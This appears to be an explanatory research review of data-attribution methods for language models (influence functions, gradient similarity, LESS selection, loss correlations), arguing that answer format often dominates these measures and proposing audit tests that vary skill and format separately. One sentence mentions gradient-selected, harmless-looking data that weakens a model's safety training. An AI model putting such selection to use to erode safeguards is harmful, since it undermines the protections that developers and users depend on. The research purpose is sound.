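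The content of the documents fits this reading. The top 100 documents included an explanation of how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. The top 500 contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, but almost never contained the answer to a reasoning question. The sample did include some of the answers to reasoning questions, and for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found an intermediate result in a document outside the top 500.

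Ruis and colleagues also found that code was heavily over-represented among the documents that influenced reasoning. This is weaker evidence because code was also over-represented for control questions that needed no reasoning and among the documents that made the models' answers less likely.

One control question stated that the slope of a line was −22 and then asked for the slope. Influences on this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those on the real slope questions, so the topic and wording of the questions can't explain much. But the control answer also had a different format. It mostly repeated that the slope was −22, while the real answer went through numbered steps with coordinates. Ruis and colleagues accept that the steps' formatting explains some of the correlation. Their most strongly correlated pair of factual questions, at 0.63, asked for the chemical symbol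 for gold and the name for a housefly larva. The two shared only their format, a short "what" question and a short answer with a word in quotation marks.

Their retraining tests used fine-tuning data, because retraining either model without the influential pretraining documents would have required far too much computation. After they removed 300 examples from a small model's data, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 23.05 when the examples were chosen using influence functions, 22.45 using plain gradient dot products, and 22.15 at random. In tests on reasoning and reading comprehension, removing the examples ranked highest by influence functions also reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing examples chosen by either of the other methods.

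### The same questions in seven formats

In most datasets, skill and format are correlated. Tests of factual knowledge are often multiple-choice, for example, so a measure that groups these tests together could be detecting either the shared skill or the shared format. Kim and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the same questions in different formats.

They took five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, school maths, science, and predicting the output of code. They put each one into seven answer formats of three classes:

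- a binary judgement (True/False or Yes/No)
- a choice of four options (labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4)
- JSON, a data format with labelled fields, as in {"answer": "Paris"}

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. Then, for each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosines between the gradients of all pairs of examples from the two datasets.

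They then corrected this average for noise, as follows:

1. Scale each gradient to a length of one, and treat it as a mixture of a direction that its whole dataset shares and independent noise: g = √c × μ + √(1 − c) × noise.
2. For two examples from the same dataset, the noise averages out and the expected cosine is c. The researchers can therefore measure c directly.
3. For examples from datasets A and B, the expected cosine is √(c_A × c_B) × cos(μ_A, μ_B).
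4. Dividing by √(c_A × c_B) leaves the cosine between the two shared directions.

For example, if the average cosine is 0.09 within one dataset and 0.04 within another, a corrected similarity of 0.4 between them means an average cosine of only 0.024 between an example from one and an example from the other. A pattern that is clear for whole datasets may therefore be hard to see in a ranking of single documents.

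Averaged over eight models from four families, the corrected cosine was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same class of format and near 0.0 for the same benchmark in different classes. For example, a maths question with options A–D had a gradient more like that of a general-knowledge question with options 1–4 than like that of the same maths question with a True/False answer. Datasets that shared neither averaged −0.001, with no pair above 0.03, so sharing a benchmark added almost nothing.

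The ordering was the same at every model size tested, from 1 to 13 billion weights. It also held at ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMo and ten of Pythia, and after each stage of OLMo's later training.

### What LESS selected

Kim and colleagues then examined the examples that LESS had chosen for three target benchmarks. The pool had about 270,000 examples, none from the benchmarks themselves, and LESS kept 13,533 for each benchmark. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it.

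| Target | Its answer format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | about 3% |
| BBH, hard reasoning problems | worked reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | about 8% |
| TydiQA, questions in many languages | short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | about 48% |

Each target's own format was over-represented, but letters still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection, or 0.2 times their pool share. LESS may therefore have selected for short answers in general as much as for letters. The figure for worked reasoning is also uncertain, because it falls from 2.4 to 1.7 if every example from the pool's chain-of-thought dataset counts as worked reasoning.

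Other work that Kim and colleagues cite suggests the same thing. For example, when researchers used gradients to find harmless-looking data that weakens a model's safety training, the selected examples were lists, bullet points and maths questions.

### How far does the objection reach?

Kim and colleagues compared the gradients of fine-tuning answers with one another, while the supporting studies measured the influence of pretraining documents on text that a model wrote. None of the seven formats includes working, so if the answer to a maths problem is "B", the gradient comes from predicting one letter, and much of it may reflect how to pick an option. The gradient of a full worked solution could reflect the arithmetic much more.

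The supporting studies also corrected for curvature, which Kim and colleagues did not. Chang and colleagues found that correcting for curvature can reduce the influence of a question's template, so it might also reduce the influence of answer format. Restricting the gradients to the middle layers might help too. Both ideas would be easy to test on the 35 datasets.

The slope results are hard to explain by format alone. The influential documents included a JavaScript function and a multiple-choice maths question, and neither looks much like an answer in numbered steps. Shared vocabulary could still account for part of their influence. Format is a more plausible explanation for the arithmetic and linear equation results, where fewer pairs of questions stood out.

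Selecting for format can be useful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has to answer with a letter may well score higher after training on examples with letter answers. They dispute what the gradients mean, not whether LESS improves scores. That improvement is uncertain, though, since the gradient cosine did no better than random selection in *DATE-LM*. A developer who wants a higher score may not care about the reason for it. But an auditor who deletes the selected examples to remove a model's knowledge of chemistry might only make the model worse at multiple-choice tests.

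### Do activations and loss correlations have the same problem?

No one appears to have repeated the seven-format experiment with activations, but there are signs that activations share the problem. Schoenegger and Roth read 60 sets of nearest neighbours in the Olmo 3 models. For one coding problem, all five neighbours by last-token activation had the same answer format as the problem, but none was obviously related to its content. They saw the same thing for some maths problems. In other cases, the activation neighbours were closer to the task than the gradient neighbours were, so we can't tell from these readings which measure depends more on format.

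Last-token activations are likely to be misleading when answers share a format. Every JSON answer ends with the same closing bracket, so part of the similarity between two such documents comes from their final token. Taking the activation at the end of the question avoids this, though the model may already be preparing an answer in the requested format.

Loss correlations may have the same problem because they are mathematically related to gradients. If the gradients mostly reflect format, the loss covariance probably does too, unless its curvature correction happens to shrink the directions that encode format. This is an inference from the mathematics, not an experimental result.

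In one experiment, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used loss correlation to find each token's 30 strongest neighbours in Pythia-14M, excluding copies of the same token. By the end of training, these neighbours predicted the token's structural class, such as a word ending or a closing bracket, better than chance for all six classes. Loss correlation therefore reflects the form of text.

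The other experiment used sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first, with no tokens in common between sequences. A model could predict the second half only by copying from the first. As a new Pythia-14M learned to do this, the losses on the repeated halves of different sequences suddenly became correlated, while those on the first halves did not. Shared words can't explain this, so loss correlation can detect a shared skill, at least a very simple one. However, every sequence that needed the skill also had the same layout.

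### When a document matters

Which documents matter can change during training. The same study shows this with a small linear network that learned the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

Early on, training on the dog improved the network's predictions for the sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network was learning how mammals differ from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse. The researchers found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses throughout training. The agreement looks somewhat better than it is, because they reported the sampler settings that best matched retraining.

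They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed the network's predictions for the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 improved them the most. A score from the finished network can't show both effects. Adding up scores over training, as TracIn does, can also hide them. If a document lowers a loss by 0.3 at one stage and raises it by 0.3 at another, the total is zero.

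The theory behind the study also predicts that loss covariance will peak while a skill is forming. Suppose two documents each have a loss of 1 under sampled weights that have the skill and 3 under those that don't. If half the samples have the skill, the difference between the two groups adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1 to the covariance. If 99% have it, the difference adds only 0.04. An auditor who samples weights near the finished model could therefore find little covariance between two documents that were both important when the model learned the skill. However, the prediction depends on treating training as Bayesian updating, and the theory does not yet fully connect this to ordinary training.

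In the public Pythia checkpoints, loss correlations between tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to strengthen after only 128 training steps, peaked at about 30,000 and then declined. To test whether timing matters, the researchers trained a model with 3 million weights several times from the same starting point, with the same data order. In each run, they quadrupled the loss on such tokens during a different 500-step window.

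| Start of the window | Effect on the attention heads that copy patterns |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | formed late or failed to form properly |
| Step 2,000 | little change |
| Step 3,000 or later | formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

Extra weight on the same kind of data could speed up a skill or disrupt it. The loss correlations in the unmodified model gave a fair indication of which would happen. But the model was tiny and each window had only one run, so the exact timings are weak evidence about larger models.

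Earlier checkpoints can help an auditor find data that the final model's scores miss, but they don't solve the format problem. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, format dominated at every checkpoint.

### Separating format from skill

Before trusting any measure to trace a capability, an auditor needs test data in which format and skill vary independently. A minimal version has two skills, such as calculating percentages and recalling capital cities, each in two formats, such as a single letter and a full written answer. The similarities between the four groups then show what the measure responds to:

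| Groups compared | Measure follows skill | Measure follows format |
|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different format | high | near zero |
| Same format, different skill | near zero | high |
| Different skill and format | near zero | near zero |

A real test should cover more skills and formats, including worked solutions, and correct each measure for noise. It should also use an external text embedding as a baseline.

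For pretraining data, the auditor could write the same procedure, such as finding the slope of a line, as prose, equations and code. They could then add documents that look similar but teach something else, such as a function that finds a line's midpoint. If the measure still picks out the slope documents in all three forms when given questions about slope, it is responding to more than layout.

The last step is to retrain the model without the documents that the measure selects and test the skill in every format. If accuracy on percentages falls both when the model answers with a letter and when it writes out a solution, the model probably learned the skill from those documents. If accuracy falls only when it answers with a letter, it mostly learned from them how to answer multiple-choice questions.
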